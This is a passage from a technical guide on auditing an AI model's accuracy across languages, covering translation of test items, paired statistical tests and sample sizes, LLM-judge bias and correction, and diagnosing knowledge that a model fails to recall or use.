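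Even good ratings from such readers do not guarantee that a translation is sound. In *HealMed*, medical experts rated the original machine translations above 4.7 out of 5 for accuracy on average, and their corrections changed only 1.1% of the words in Zulu. Yet scores shifted most in Zulu after the corrections. Some of that shift may be ordinary variation between runs, but correcting a single word, such as a missing "not", can also reverse the meaning of a sentence.

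Someone who knows both the language and the trade can translate each question, and a second such person can then answer it from the translation alone. If the second person's answer differs from the key, either the translation or the original needs work. The translator should see the whole item, including any answer options. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) warns that automated translation without context can introduce inconsistencies and grammatical errors, particularly in lower-resource languages. In a language with grammatical gender, for example, a mismatched ending could reveal that an option is wrong.

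### Mixed language, dialect and answer format

A Hindi-speaking technician might type "compressor ki service kitne ghante baad karni hai?", which mixes English nouns into Hindi grammar. Translators tend to remove such mixing or add it in the wrong places. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government AI institutes put safety tests into nine languages besides English. It concludes that literal translation was insufficient, and notes that English names left in the prompts made them mixed-language text, which made the tests less effective.

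However, some mixing is correct. Clinicians consulted for *HealMed* said that Thai doctors keep many technical terms in English because no authoritative Thai version exists, while Japanese doctors mostly prefer Japanese terms but often use English for laboratory tests and scans. For the parallel set, the tester should agree with local specialists on which terms stay in English and apply that rule throughout. Native speakers' own questions should keep their original wording and spelling. Romanized Hindi, for example, has no standard spelling, so the same phrase can appear in several forms.

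Evaluators also need to choose a dialect. A company with customers in Mexico should have Mexicans write or check its Spanish questions and state in its report that the results are for Mexican Spanish. Answers can also confuse a language with a close relative, as happened with Malay and with Cantonese in the exercise Vij and colleagues describe.

The answer key has to account for local facts. "What voltage does this compressor need?" may have different correct answers in India and the United States. If the Hindi version doesn't name the country, an assistant that assumes India will be marked wrong under an American answer key. Questions in every language should name the place, the product version and the unit wherever these affect the answer.

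The answer format affects the measured gap. Suppose a model knows 80% of the answers in English and 60% in Hindi, and guesses at random among four options when it doesn't know. It will score 85% in English and 70% in Hindi, so a 20-point gap looks like a 15-point gap. Multiple choice also can't detect an answer that omits a deadline, which was the main problem with Spanish answers in the voting audit by de la Fuente and colleagues. Free answers are closer to real use, but they take more work to grade and graders can make mistakes. Multiple choice is adequate for a quick check of many languages, but the main test should use free answers if the deployed assistant writes them.

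The mix of tasks can matter more than the choice of languages. In tests by Du and colleagues, accuracy at identifying the topic of a text was about the same in other languages as in English, but accuracy at judging whether one statement follows from another was 9.8 points lower. An audit made up mostly of easy tasks like topic identification would therefore show a small gap even if users mainly ask for help with harder ones.

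### Keeping everything else the same

An audit should use the same model version, instructions, reasoning setting, document store, search settings and apparent user location for every language. De la Fuente and colleagues, for example, sent every question from a location in the relevant state and with no earlier conversation. Search results may still differ between languages. If a Spanish question leads the assistant to worse pages, that is part of the gap the audit is meant to measure.

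If the tester runs all the English questions on Monday and the Hindi ones on Friday, any change in accuracy from a model update on Wednesday will look like a language gap. It is safer to send the different language versions of each question close together, in random order, and to record the date and model version with each answer.

A useful check is to run the English questions twice and compare the two runs as if they were different languages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test of this kind, comparing two samples from the same model. If two English runs regularly differ by 3 points, a 3-point gap between English and Hindi is weak evidence of unequal accuracy.

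### Setting the pass standard first

The tester should write down what counts as a pass before seeing any results, because almost any result can look acceptable afterwards. An average across languages is a poor criterion. If an assistant gets 90% right in nine languages and 40% in a tenth, its average is 85%, but people who use the tenth language still get wrong answers more often than right ones.

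A limit on the gap deals with that case, but an operator can meet it by lowering accuracy in English. Suppose the assistant scores 85% in English and 77% in Hindi, and the limit is 5 points. Switching to a cheaper model that scores 78% in English and 77% in Hindi would shrink the gap to 1 point without improving accuracy in Hindi. A minimum accuracy prevents this, but on its own a minimum of 80% would pass an assistant that scores 97% in English and 81% in Hindi, a gap of 16 points.

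It is usually best to set both a minimum accuracy for every language and a maximum gap between languages, for example 80% and 5 points. How strict these limits should be depends on the harm a wrong answer can do, and partly on moral and legal considerations. The tester should also record English accuracy before and after any change, because the gap can shrink when English accuracy falls.

### How many questions are enough

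Suppose a tester asks an assistant 400 parallel questions in English and Hindi, with these results:

| | Right in Hindi | Wrong in Hindi | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right in English** | 290 | 50 | 340 |
| **Wrong in English** | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| **Total** | 308 | 92 | 400 |

The assistant is right 85% of the time in English (340 out of 400) and 77% in Hindi (308 out of 400), a gap of 8 points. To find out whether chance could explain this, the tester can use McNemar's test, which looks only at the questions with different results in the two languages. The other 332 don't favour either language. If language made no difference, the remaining 68 would split about evenly, like coin tosses. They actually split 50 to 18. With *b* and *c* again for the numbers right only in English and only in Hindi, the test statistic is:

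(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 32² / 68 ≈ 15.1

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, and a value of 15.1 or more about once in 10,000 tests. So the gap is very unlikely to result from which questions the tester happened to choose.

The size of the gap is less certain. With *n* for the number of questions, an approximate 95% confidence interval is:

(*b* − *c*)/*n* ± 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

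This comes to 8 points plus or minus 4, or about 4 to 12 points. With only 100 questions in the same proportions (rounded, 73 right in both languages, 12 only in English, 4 only in Hindi and 11 in neither), the gap would still be 8 points, but the interval would run from about 0 to 16, too wide for the tester to tell a trivial gap from a very serious one.

With so few questions, the version of the test also matters. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares five versions and advises against two common ones, the exact conditional test and the one with a continuity correction, because they miss too many real differences. It recommends the "mid-p" version instead. For the 100-question example, the ordinary test gives a probability of 4.6%, the mid-p version 4.9% and the exact test 7.7%. Only the exact test's result is above the usual 5% line.

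Using the same questions in both languages makes the test more precise. If the tester had asked 400 questions in English and 400 unrelated ones in Hindi and got the same scores, the interval would have run from about 3 to 13 points. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that, across 40 comparisons between models, the usual formula for separate sets of questions gave about twice as many questions as a paired comparison needed.

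Kotawala also gives the formula for planning a paired test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap *g* at the usual 5% level, the number of questions needed is about:

*n* = 7.85 × (*d* − *g*²) / *g*²

Here *d* is the share of questions on which the two languages have different results, which a small pilot can estimate. In the example, *d* is 68 out of 400, or 17%.

| Real gap | Questions needed if *d* is 17% |
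|---|---|
| 8 points | about 200 |
| 5 points | about 530 |
| 4 points | about 830 |
| 2 points | about 3,300 |

Halving the gap to be detected roughly quadruples the number of questions needed, so 200 questions are too few to test a limit of 2 points. Most general-purpose calculators assume separate samples, so testers should use them with care. In one of Kotawala's examples, the right number of questions was 1,028, but applying the textbook adjustment for pairing to the output of common tools gave 515.

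The tester also has to decide in advance whether the operator must show that the assistant is good enough or a critic must show that it isn't. A small test favours the side that doesn't have to prove its case, because its intervals are wide. In the 400-question example, Hindi accuracy is 77%, with an interval of about 73% to 81%, so true accuracy could just reach an 80% minimum. The gap's interval of 4 to 12 points also includes the 5-point limit. If the operator has to prove its case, the whole interval should be on the passing side of the limit, and meeting the 80% minimum would take a score of about 84% on 400 questions. If the critic has to, the whole interval should be on the failing side, and this assistant would not fail on either limit.

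These intervals don't account for translation errors. Someone should read all 110 questions that the assistant got wrong in at least one language. If 10 of the 50 "English only" questions were mistranslated, and the assistant answered them correctly once they were fixed, the gap would fall to 5.5 points. Checking only those 50 would bias the result, since nearly every correction would shrink the gap. Someone should also read a sample of the other 290. Peter and colleagues had to inspect translations manually to find one that had changed Tuesday to Thursday, because most models had inferred the intended meaning and answered correctly.

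The intervals also assume that the questions are independent and represent the ones users ask. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Operators normally care about the second. If the 400 questions are 100 questions with four spellings or paraphrases each, the uncertainty may be closer to that of 100 independent questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* handles this by resampling questions together with all their paraphrases.

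### Repeated runs and many languages

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, the variation between repeated answers to the same question, from data noise, the variation that comes from which questions were chosen. Repeating the test and averaging the results reduces only prediction noise. Wang found that prediction noise was usually larger when comparing models, so repetition can help a lot. On a programming test with 164 questions, a paired comparison needed a difference of about 8 points to reach significance with one run, but only 2 to 4 points after averaging.

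Language comparisons may behave differently, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose half the variance in the 400-question example comes from prediction noise. Five runs in each language would narrow the interval from plus or minus 4 points to about 3.1, and further runs could not narrow it below about 2.8. Asking 2,000 different questions once in each language would produce the same number of answers and narrow the interval to about 1.8. New questions are therefore more informative, but someone has to write, translate and check them, while repeating a run takes only computing time and grading.

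The five answers to a question do not count as five questions, so the tester should calculate the share of correct answers to each question in each language, then compare those shares question by question. McNemar's test no longer applies, because the scores aren't just right or wrong. A paired *t*-test will work, as will a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the questions.

Testing more languages raises the chance of a false alarm. If a tester compares 20 languages with English at the 5% level and none has a real gap, the chance of at least one "significant" result is about 64% if the comparisons are independent. The comparisons share the same English answers, so they aren't fully independent, but the risk is still considerable. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of languages. For 20 languages, the test statistic for each one then has to reach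 about 9.1 instead of 3.84. The 400-question example, at 15.1, would still be significant, but the 100-question version, at 4.0, would not. Detecting an 8-point gap would take about 380 questions per language, up from 200.

This correction makes it less likely that a test will report gaps that don't exist, but more likely that it will miss real ones. For an assistant that gives medical or safety advice, missing a gap may be the worse mistake, so a language whose gap is significant only without the correction deserves another look before anyone clears it. The lowest score among 20 languages also tends to exaggerate that language's gap, because a language can come last partly through bad luck. Retesting it with new questions gives a fairer estimate.

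## Grading answers in many languages

After the assistant answers the parallel questions, a person or program has to decide which answers are right. If the grading is stricter or less accurate in one language than another, it can create a false gap in accuracy between them or hide a real one.

### A scale with five grades

*SimpleQA*, a set of short factual questions from *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), has three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) adds a fourth for partial answers, and de la Fuente and colleagues separated outdated answers from other wrong ones in their voting audit, which makes five grades in total. The examples below answer the technician's question about a compressor that needs service every 500 operating hours.

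| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete | Contains everything the user needs and nothing false | "Every 500 operating hours" |
| Correct but incomplete | Contains nothing false but omits something the user needs | "Every 500 hours", without saying that only operating hours count |
| Outdated | Was true once but no longer is | "Every 400 operating hours", from an older edition of the manual |
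| Wrong | Conflicts with the answer key or contains an invented detail | "Every 250 operating hours" |
| No answer | Gives the user nothing to act on | "Please contact your dealer" |

These distinctions help identify what to fix. For example, outdated answers suggest an old document in the store, while incomplete ones suggest that the model found the right page but left something out. Counting incomplete answers as a pass can shrink the gap considerably, as it did in the voting audit, so the tester should also decide in advance whether to do so.

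Graders also need rules for borderline cases. *SimpleQA* requires numbers to be correct to the last significant figure of the key, so if the key is 120,000, then 115,000 and 124,000 pass but 113,000 does not. That rule would be far too loose for a pressure limit, so a technical answer key should state the tolerance for each question. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) lists other answers that automatic graders often disagree about, such as right answers that add information or correct a mistaken assumption in the question.

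Accuracy, language and clarity each need a separate mark. If the assistant answers a Hindi question correctly but in English, a single grade would either hide the wrong choice of language or make it look like a factual error.

### Who or what does the grading

The cheapest grader is a program that searches the answer for the right figure. But a search for "500" misses the same number written in Devanagari digits and accepts a wrong answer such as "not every 500 hours". This kind of program caused part of the false French gap that Peter and colleagues found.

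Native speakers who know the trade can judge meaning, completeness and wording, but they are expensive. If two people each grade 400 answers in each of two languages and spend three minutes on each answer, the work takes 80 hours. Graders can also be inconsistent. In the joint testing exercise by government AI institutes, Vij and colleagues found that graders sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Different people usually grade different languages, which is a more serious problem for measuring a gap. If the Hindi grader is stricter than the English one, the assistant will look worse in Hindi even if the answers are equally good.

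An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades another model's answers. It can check thousands of answers against a key in a few hours, at a small fraction of the cost of human graders. However, it may apply the same grading instructions less well in some languages than in others.

Translating the answers into English first lets a compressor engineer who reads no Hindi grade them, or lets an LLM judge work in its best language. But the grade then depends partly on the translation, which may drop the word "operating" or turn a garbled sentence into a clear one. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) tested this approach with four open models that rated translations in 11 African languages. When the judges translated each text into English before rating it, their scores correlated with human scores at 0.24 to 0.33. When they were instead told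 to act as professional translators, the correlation was 0.37 to 0.42. Those ratings covered fluency, which translation obscures, so translating first may do less harm when the judge is checking a fact such as a service interval.

The effect also depends on the language. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared a judge's scores for original responses with its scores for their English translations. The two sets of scores were close for most languages, but for Zulu the scores for the translations were shifted and more extreme.

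For most audits, the best choice is to have an LLM judge grade every answer and people grade a random sample in each language to measure the judge's errors. This costs less than having people grade everything, but if the judge is poor in some language, people may have to do most of the grading there.

### What kappa measures

Studies of graders often report agreement as *kappa*, which allows for the agreement that chance would produce:

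κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two graders agree on 90 of 100 answers. If each accepts half of the answers, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is 0.8. If each accepts 90 answers, chance agreement is 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and kappa is only 0.44. Kappa can therefore be low when almost all the answers are right, even if the graders rarely disagree. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two graders, and Fleiss' kappa is used for more than two.

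*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested five models on parallel questions and answers from five datasets covering 25 languages. Fu and Liu treated each language as a separate grader to see whether a model gave the same verdict on the same answer in every language. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, averaged about 0.3, and they took this as evidence that the models were not yet reliable multilingual judges.

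That figure understates the judges' consistency, because every answer in the study was a correct reference answer. On one set of reading questions, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers and had a kappa of 0.14, while GPT-4o accepted 92.0% and had a kappa of 0.37. We can infer from these rates that GPT-3.5 gave the same verdict in any two languages about 96% of the time, compared with 91% for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 was therefore more accurate and more consistent, despite its lower kappa. Mehrabi and colleagues found the same effect in their own data, where kappa fell towards zero despite substantial raw agreement.

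Still, the five judges in the study rejected between 15% and 44% of the correct answers to mathematics problems. The study included no wrong answers, so it did not measure how often the judges would accept them. All five judges are models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

The results also suggest ways to make a judge more consistent. Yes-or-no verdicts usually varied less between languages than scores from 1 to 5, and GPT-4o's scores varied less when it also had to explain them. A tester could therefore replace the 1-to-5 scale with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer gives an interval, whether its figure matches the key and whether it specifies operating hours.

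### Judges that are too lenient

A judge can also score answers too high in some languages. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026), eight automatic graders rated the same content in 23 languages and tended to give higher scores in languages with less digital text. The language models among them gave Hindi and Hebrew some of the highest scores and Italian, French and Spanish some of the lowest, and the spread was about half a point on a five-point scale.

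The usual check, whether a judge prefers the better of two answers, doesn't detect whether it is more lenient in some languages than in others. The judges often chose the better answer more than 90% of the time, but when Zhou and colleagues set one pass mark for all languages, the share of answers that passed differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points. For GPT-4.1-mini, a newer judge, the difference was 14 to 20 points. A judge that compares answers with a key probably has less room for leniency than one that rates general quality, but testers still need to check how often it accepts wrong answers in each language.

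Small changes to the instructions can also shift the scores. When Mehrabi and colleagues translated the instructions into the language of the answers, average scores for the same content rose by 0.83 points with Gemma 3 and fell by 0.32 with Aya Expanse. Native speakers had checked only some of these translations, so poor wording may explain part of the change. The tester should measure a judge's errors with the exact instructions the audit will use, and measure them again if those instructions change.

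LLM judges are poorly suited to comparing answers across languages or assessing style. According to *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), most judges prefer an English answer to one in another language, regardless of which is correct, so a judge should grade only one answer at a time. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) finds that judges favour machine-translated text over human-written text, especially in low-resource languages. Native speakers should therefore decide whether an assistant's Hindi, for example, sounds natural.

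### Checking the judge in each language

Researchers often skip these checks. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used LLM judges on several languages or on low-resource ones. Eight had no direct check of the judge's reliability, and three of those graded answers in low-resource languages. Another 23 compared the judge with human grades or reference labels, but not always in the languages that mattered. In one paper, the judge was built for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared with human ratings only in English.

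In the joint testing exercise published in January 2026, an LLM judge labelled whether each response was a refusal and whether it was acceptable, and native speakers then reviewed the labels. The judge missed refusals in Farsi unless they came at the start of the response, a problem that an English check can overlook. The models often began with an explanation and declined only later, perhaps because an outright refusal can seem impolite to Farsi speakers. Counting these late refusals as answers would make coverage in Farsi look higher than it is.

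In six of the ten languages, the judge and the human graders disagreed on more than 5% of the responses, with the highest rates in Telugu (15.0%) and Japanese (18.9%). The most common reason was that the judge accepted responses that opened with a warning but then gave harmful details. Some of the disagreements may be human errors, because most languages had few graders and Farsi had only one.

A newer judge did much better in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, October 2026), a study of refusals in five Indian languages. Native speakers reviewed 320 of the judge's labels in each language. Agreement between judge and reviewer (Cohen's kappa) was between 0.85 and 0.91 in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Kannada, but only 0.56 in Telugu, where they disagreed on 68 responses. In all 68, the judge labelled the response a refusal and the reviewer did not.

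Four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements. The 320 responses came from only 16 prompts, with 20 responses to each from different models and settings, so a dispute about one prompt could count up to 20 times. On the other 12 prompts, the judge and the reviewer agreed about 91% of the time, close to the 93% to 96% in the other four languages. The low Telugu figure may therefore reflect a few difficult prompts more than a general weakness in Telugu.

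It is also unclear whether the judge or the reviewer was right. A second model, GPT-6 Luna, agreed with the judge on 94% of a larger set of Telugu responses. Both models may have made the same mistake, or the reviewer may have defined refusal differently. The study's rules counted a response that only offered a safe alternative as a refusal, which a reviewer could easily see as help. A second Telugu reviewer could have helped settle this, but Garg and colleagues had only one reviewer per language.

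Agreement in all five languages may also be too high, because the reviewers saw the judge's label before giving their own. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) warns that people tend to confirm a model's suggestion if it seems plausible. Recognising a refusal is usually easier than checking a technical fact, so a high kappa here doesn't show that the same judge could grade answers about compressors.

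### How a judge can produce a false gap

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. *Sensitivity* is the share of right answers it accepts, and *specificity* is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 parallel questions in English and Swahili and gets 80% right in each language. The judge has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 95% in English, but only 85% and 90% in Swahili.

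| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 784 of 800 | 680 of 800 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| Total accepted | 794 of 1,000 | 700 of 1,000 |
| Measured accuracy | 79.4% | 70.0% |

The measured gap is 9.4 points, although the true gap is zero. Asking more questions would only make the false gap look more certain, because the judge would keep making the same kinds of errors.

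A lenient judge can have the opposite effect. Suppose true accuracy in Swahili is 65%, and the judge accepts 98% of right answers but also 35% of wrong ones. Measured accuracy would be about 76%, so a real gap of 15 points would look like a gap of about 3.

A sample graded by people can correct both errors. The judge's acceptance rate is made up of the right answers it accepts and the wrong ones it accepts:

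measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For English, this is (0.794 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.744 / 0.93 = 80%. For Swahili, it is (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.60 / 0.75 = 80%, so the false gap disappears. The formula dates from 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to LLM judges. It works only with two possible verdicts, so the tester first has to group the five grades into pass and fail.

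Each language needs its own human-graded sample. If the tester applied the English error rates to Swahili, the corrected accuracy would be (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.93, or about 70%, and the false gap would grow from 9.4 to 10.1 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies the same mistake in comparisons between models. In one case, using the same error rates for two models made the more accurate model appear less accurate than the other.

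The correction also adds uncertainty, because the sample gives only estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the judge grades 400 Swahili answers and people grade a separate random sample of 200. The formula from Lee and colleagues gives a 95% interval of about plus or minus 9 points for the corrected accuracy. The human grades alone would give 80% plus or minus 5.5 points. Even if the judge graded 4,000 answers, the corrected figure would be uncertain by almost 7 points.

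In English, where the judge makes fewer errors, the corrected interval would be about 5 points with 400 answers and under 3 with 4,000. A judge therefore saves the most human work in the languages where it is most accurate, but those often aren't the languages that most need checking. Fiedler found that PPI++ works better with weak judges. This method takes the accuracy that human graders found on the sample and adjusts it by part of the difference between the judge's acceptance rates on the full test and on the sample.

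The human-graded sample must include answers that the judge accepted as well as ones it rejected, or it can't show how often the judge accepts wrong answers. If the assistant is usually right, a random sample may contain few wrong answers, which makes specificity hard to estimate. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes how to make more by deliberately damaging good reference answers. A tester could change 500 hours to 5,000 or remove "operating" and see whether the judge still accepts the answer. Artificial errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so this test can show that a judge is bad but not that it is good enough.

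### A procedure for blind double grading

In *blind double grading*, two people grade each answer without seeing each other's grades or the judge's. They compare the two language versions side by side only after recording their grades.

1. Write the answer key, with units, tolerances and the details that a complete answer needs. Have the graders for every language try the rules on practice answers and settle any disagreements before the real grading begins.
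2. Draw the same random set of questions in every language. Remove the model's name and the LLM judge's grade from each answer, and shuffle the answers.
3. Have two people who know the language and the trade grade each answer independently. They will see which language it is in, so at least one of them should also grade the English answers, to show whether one language is getting stricter treatment. Keep the two versions of a question well apart.
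4. Calculate raw agreement and kappa for each language, and check whether a few questions cause most of the disagreements, as in Telugu. If so, the key may be unclear or the translation faulty.
5. Ask a third person to settle the disagreements without knowing who gave which grade. Only then reveal the LLM judge's grades and calculate its sensitivity and specificity. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a similar order of work, in which annotators saw a model's labels only after making their own judgements and an expert later resolved disagreements.
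6. Put the English answer and the other-language answer to each question next to each other, and have a bilingual grader decide whether their content justifies the grades. Include every pair with different grades and a random sample of pairs with the same grade, since uneven grading can also hide a real difference. If the review changes how a rule applies, regrade every answer that the rule affects, in all languages, and report the gap before and after the changes.

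## Telling missing knowledge from knowledge the model fails to use

After grading, the tester has a list of questions that the assistant answered correctly in English and wrongly in Hindi. To find out why, the tester can first turn off search and document access, so that every answer comes from the language model's stored knowledge. General technical facts, such as the boiling point of a common refrigerant, work better for this test than one compressor's service interval, which the model may not have stored in any language.

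There are four main explanations for such an error, and more than one can apply.

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the fact | Ask repeatedly in several languages, with and without answer options | No better than guessing in any language |
| It learned the fact but doesn't reach it from Hindi | Have it translate the question and reason in another language | The answer becomes right, while more reasoning in Hindi doesn't help |
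| It reaches the fact but loses it in answering | Ask in Hindi but request the answer in English | Right in English, wrong in Hindi |
| Its answers vary more in Hindi | Ask the same Hindi question many times | The right answer is the most common one, but wrong ones often appear |

### Facts the model never learned

Consistently right answers in at least one language show that the model learned a fact, but wrong answers don't prove that it didn't. Researchers who train their own models can learn more by controlling the training text. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a model trained on English and continued its training on Persian. For one version, they first removed every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of their 500 test facts. They then had the model choose between five similar answers to each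 question.

Of the facts the model got right in English, it got 59.7% right in Persian after training on the full Persian text, and 39.9% when the sentences about the subjects of those facts were left out. Removing a similar amount of unrelated text did not lower the score, so the loss came from the missing facts. Random guessing among five answers would score 20%, but the original English-only model scored 27.5% in Persian, which is a fairer baseline. Adjusted for that baseline, about 44% of the facts were available in Persian with the full text and 17% without the sentences about their subjects. The model could still give the other facts in English, but that would have been of little benefit to a Persian speaker.

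Facts carried over better when their subjects were common in the English text. Facts about subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions hardly carried over, while those about subjects with 100,000 to 10 million mentions reached 46% to 51%. An obscure technical fact is therefore among the least likely to carry over. But these models had only 572 million parameters, and Persian and English don't share a script, so the percentages are a poor guide to the strongest models.

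In frontier models, missing knowledge seems to be a less common problem than failed recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) attributes more than 70% of GPT-5.2's factual errors to failure to recall facts the model had learned. The frontier models in the study failed to recall 26% to 34% of facts when answering directly, but only 11% to 12% when they could reason first. These figures are about recall in general, not differences between languages.

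### Facts the model doesn't reach from one language

If a model gives the right answer after switching languages, the fact was there all along. The comparison has to allow for the extra reasoning, though, which might have helped in the original language too. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* includes this control. Its general-knowledge test covers 13 languages, with these percentages of correct answers:

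| Method | English | Japanese | All languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 66.5 | 39.3 | 54.6 |
| One run, reasoning in the question's language | 72.6 | 52.6 | 62.1 |
| Majority of 13 runs in the question's language | 70.0 | 53.3 | 61.2 |
| One run, reasoning in a language the model chose | 74.3 | 70.6 | 70.6 |

Reasoning in Japanese raised accuracy in Japanese by about 13 points, and letting the model choose which language to reason in added another 18. The gap between English and Japanese fell from 27.2 points to 3.7. These gaps are approximate because not every fact appeared in every language, but missing knowledge clearly didn't cause most of the Japanese shortfall. In Hindi, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance (65.1% with a direct answer and 67.2% with a free choice of language). The study tested models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast, so the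 problem isn't limited to small open models.

Names are a common obstacle to using knowledge across languages. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, used questions based on Wikipedia pages that exist in only one language. When they translated the questions but left names in the original language, Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60% to 70% of the lost accuracy. A tester can try this by changing a product name in a Hindi question from Devanagari to Latin letters.

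*PolyFact* (2026) summarises studies of models' internal workings that trace the failure to one of two steps. Either the model doesn't connect the question to a representation that its languages share, or it finds the answer but doesn't put it into the right words. A tester can tell these apart by varying the languages of the question and the answer independently. Suppose a model gets 90% right when both are in English, 74% when only the question is in Hindi, 87% when only the answer is, and 71% when both are. Switching the question to Hindi lowers accuracy by 16 points and switching the answer lowers it by only 3, so improving the model's written Hindi would help little. The tester should also have the model translate the Hindi questions without answering them, to check that it understood them.

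### Knowledge that doesn't reach the verdict

With an open model, researchers can also look for the answer in the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fair Fact-Checking* with eight models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. They presented 1,500 claims, half true and half false, in English and seven other languages, and compared how strongly each model favoured TRUE over FALSE as its next word.

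Their measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A general tendency to answer "true" doesn't affect AUROC, because it raises the scores of true and false claims alike.

On average, the models ranked about 87 of every 100 true-false pairs correctly in English and 82 in the other languages (scores of 0.870 and 0.823, a gap of 0.046 before rounding). The two smallest models had much larger gaps, 0.116 for Llama-3B and 0.130 for Mistral-7B. In Arabic, Llama-3B scored 0.523, barely better than guessing.

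Ahmad and colleagues then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether a claim is true. For Llama-3B in Arabic, the probe scored 0.871, so the activations contained far more information about the truth than the model's verdicts did. With *P* for the probe's score and *V* for the score of the model's own verdict, the language gap has two parts:

gap = (*P*<sub>English</sub> − *P*<sub>other</sub>) + [(*P*<sub>other</sub> − *V*<sub>other</sub>) − (*P*<sub>English</sub> − *V*<sub>English</sub>)]

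The first part of the gap is information that is weaker in the activations. The second is the extra loss between the activations and the verdict, which the study calls the read-out. They average 0.026 and 0.021, so a little under half of the gap is knowledge that the model holds but doesn't use. The abstract's statement that the models "largely" hold the answer is therefore too strong as an explanation of the gap.

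The average also hides large differences between models, which appear when the same subtraction is done for each one:

| Model | English advantage | Weaker information | Extra read-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 0.116 | 0.030 | 0.087 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.130 | 0.070 | 0.060 |
| Gemma-9B | 0.040 | 0.013 | 0.027 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.014 |
| Gemma-27B | 0.027 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
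| Qwen-32B | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 0.014 | 0.051 | −0.037 |
| Llama-70B | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.001 |

Most of the read-out loss comes from the two smallest models. The three largest either have almost none or read out knowledge more efficiently in other languages than in English. The finding that nearly half of the gap comes from unused knowledge may therefore not hold for the strongest current models, which the study didn't test.

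A probe can also overstate what a model knows, because it learns from labelled examples. Nearly three quarters of the claims were about twin cities, shared borders or official languages. A probe might learn that two places in the same region are more likely to share a border, even if the model hasn't stored which places do. Comparing probes across languages cancels some of this error, but perhaps not all of it. Poor translation may also make the information look weaker than it is in some languages. The Polish claims, for example, left nouns in their dictionary form where Polish grammar requires a different ending.

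Ahmad and colleagues developed RoSh to recover the unused knowledge. It shifts and rotates each language's activations to line up with the English ones. RoSh calculates the correction from 750 paired claims and applies it at up to three layers of the model, without retraining. Llama-3B's score in Arabic rose from 0.523 to 0.841, and the average gap fell from 0.046 to 0.011. When the researchers paired claims with the wrong English counterparts, scores fell well below the unmodified model's, so the improvement depends on matching meanings.

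RoSh closed about three quarters of the gap, although read-out loss accounted for less than half of it. It could do this because the English read-out also loses information, and RoSh corrected only the other languages. Their read-out became more efficient than the English one, which partly made up for the weaker information in those languages. The study tested only one-word verdicts, TRUE or FALSE in every language, so its results don't show how much knowledge a model loses when it writes a full answer in Arabic.

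A software fault can look like missing knowledge. DeepSeek-67B first ran with a faulty tokenizer that deleted all non-Latin text, so every Arabic, Chinese and Russian prompt was empty. Its Chinese score rose from 0.501 to 0.855 once the team loaded a working tokenizer. Anyone who runs an open model should convert a few questions in each language to tokens and back, and check that the text is unchanged.

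### Accepting true statements and rejecting false ones

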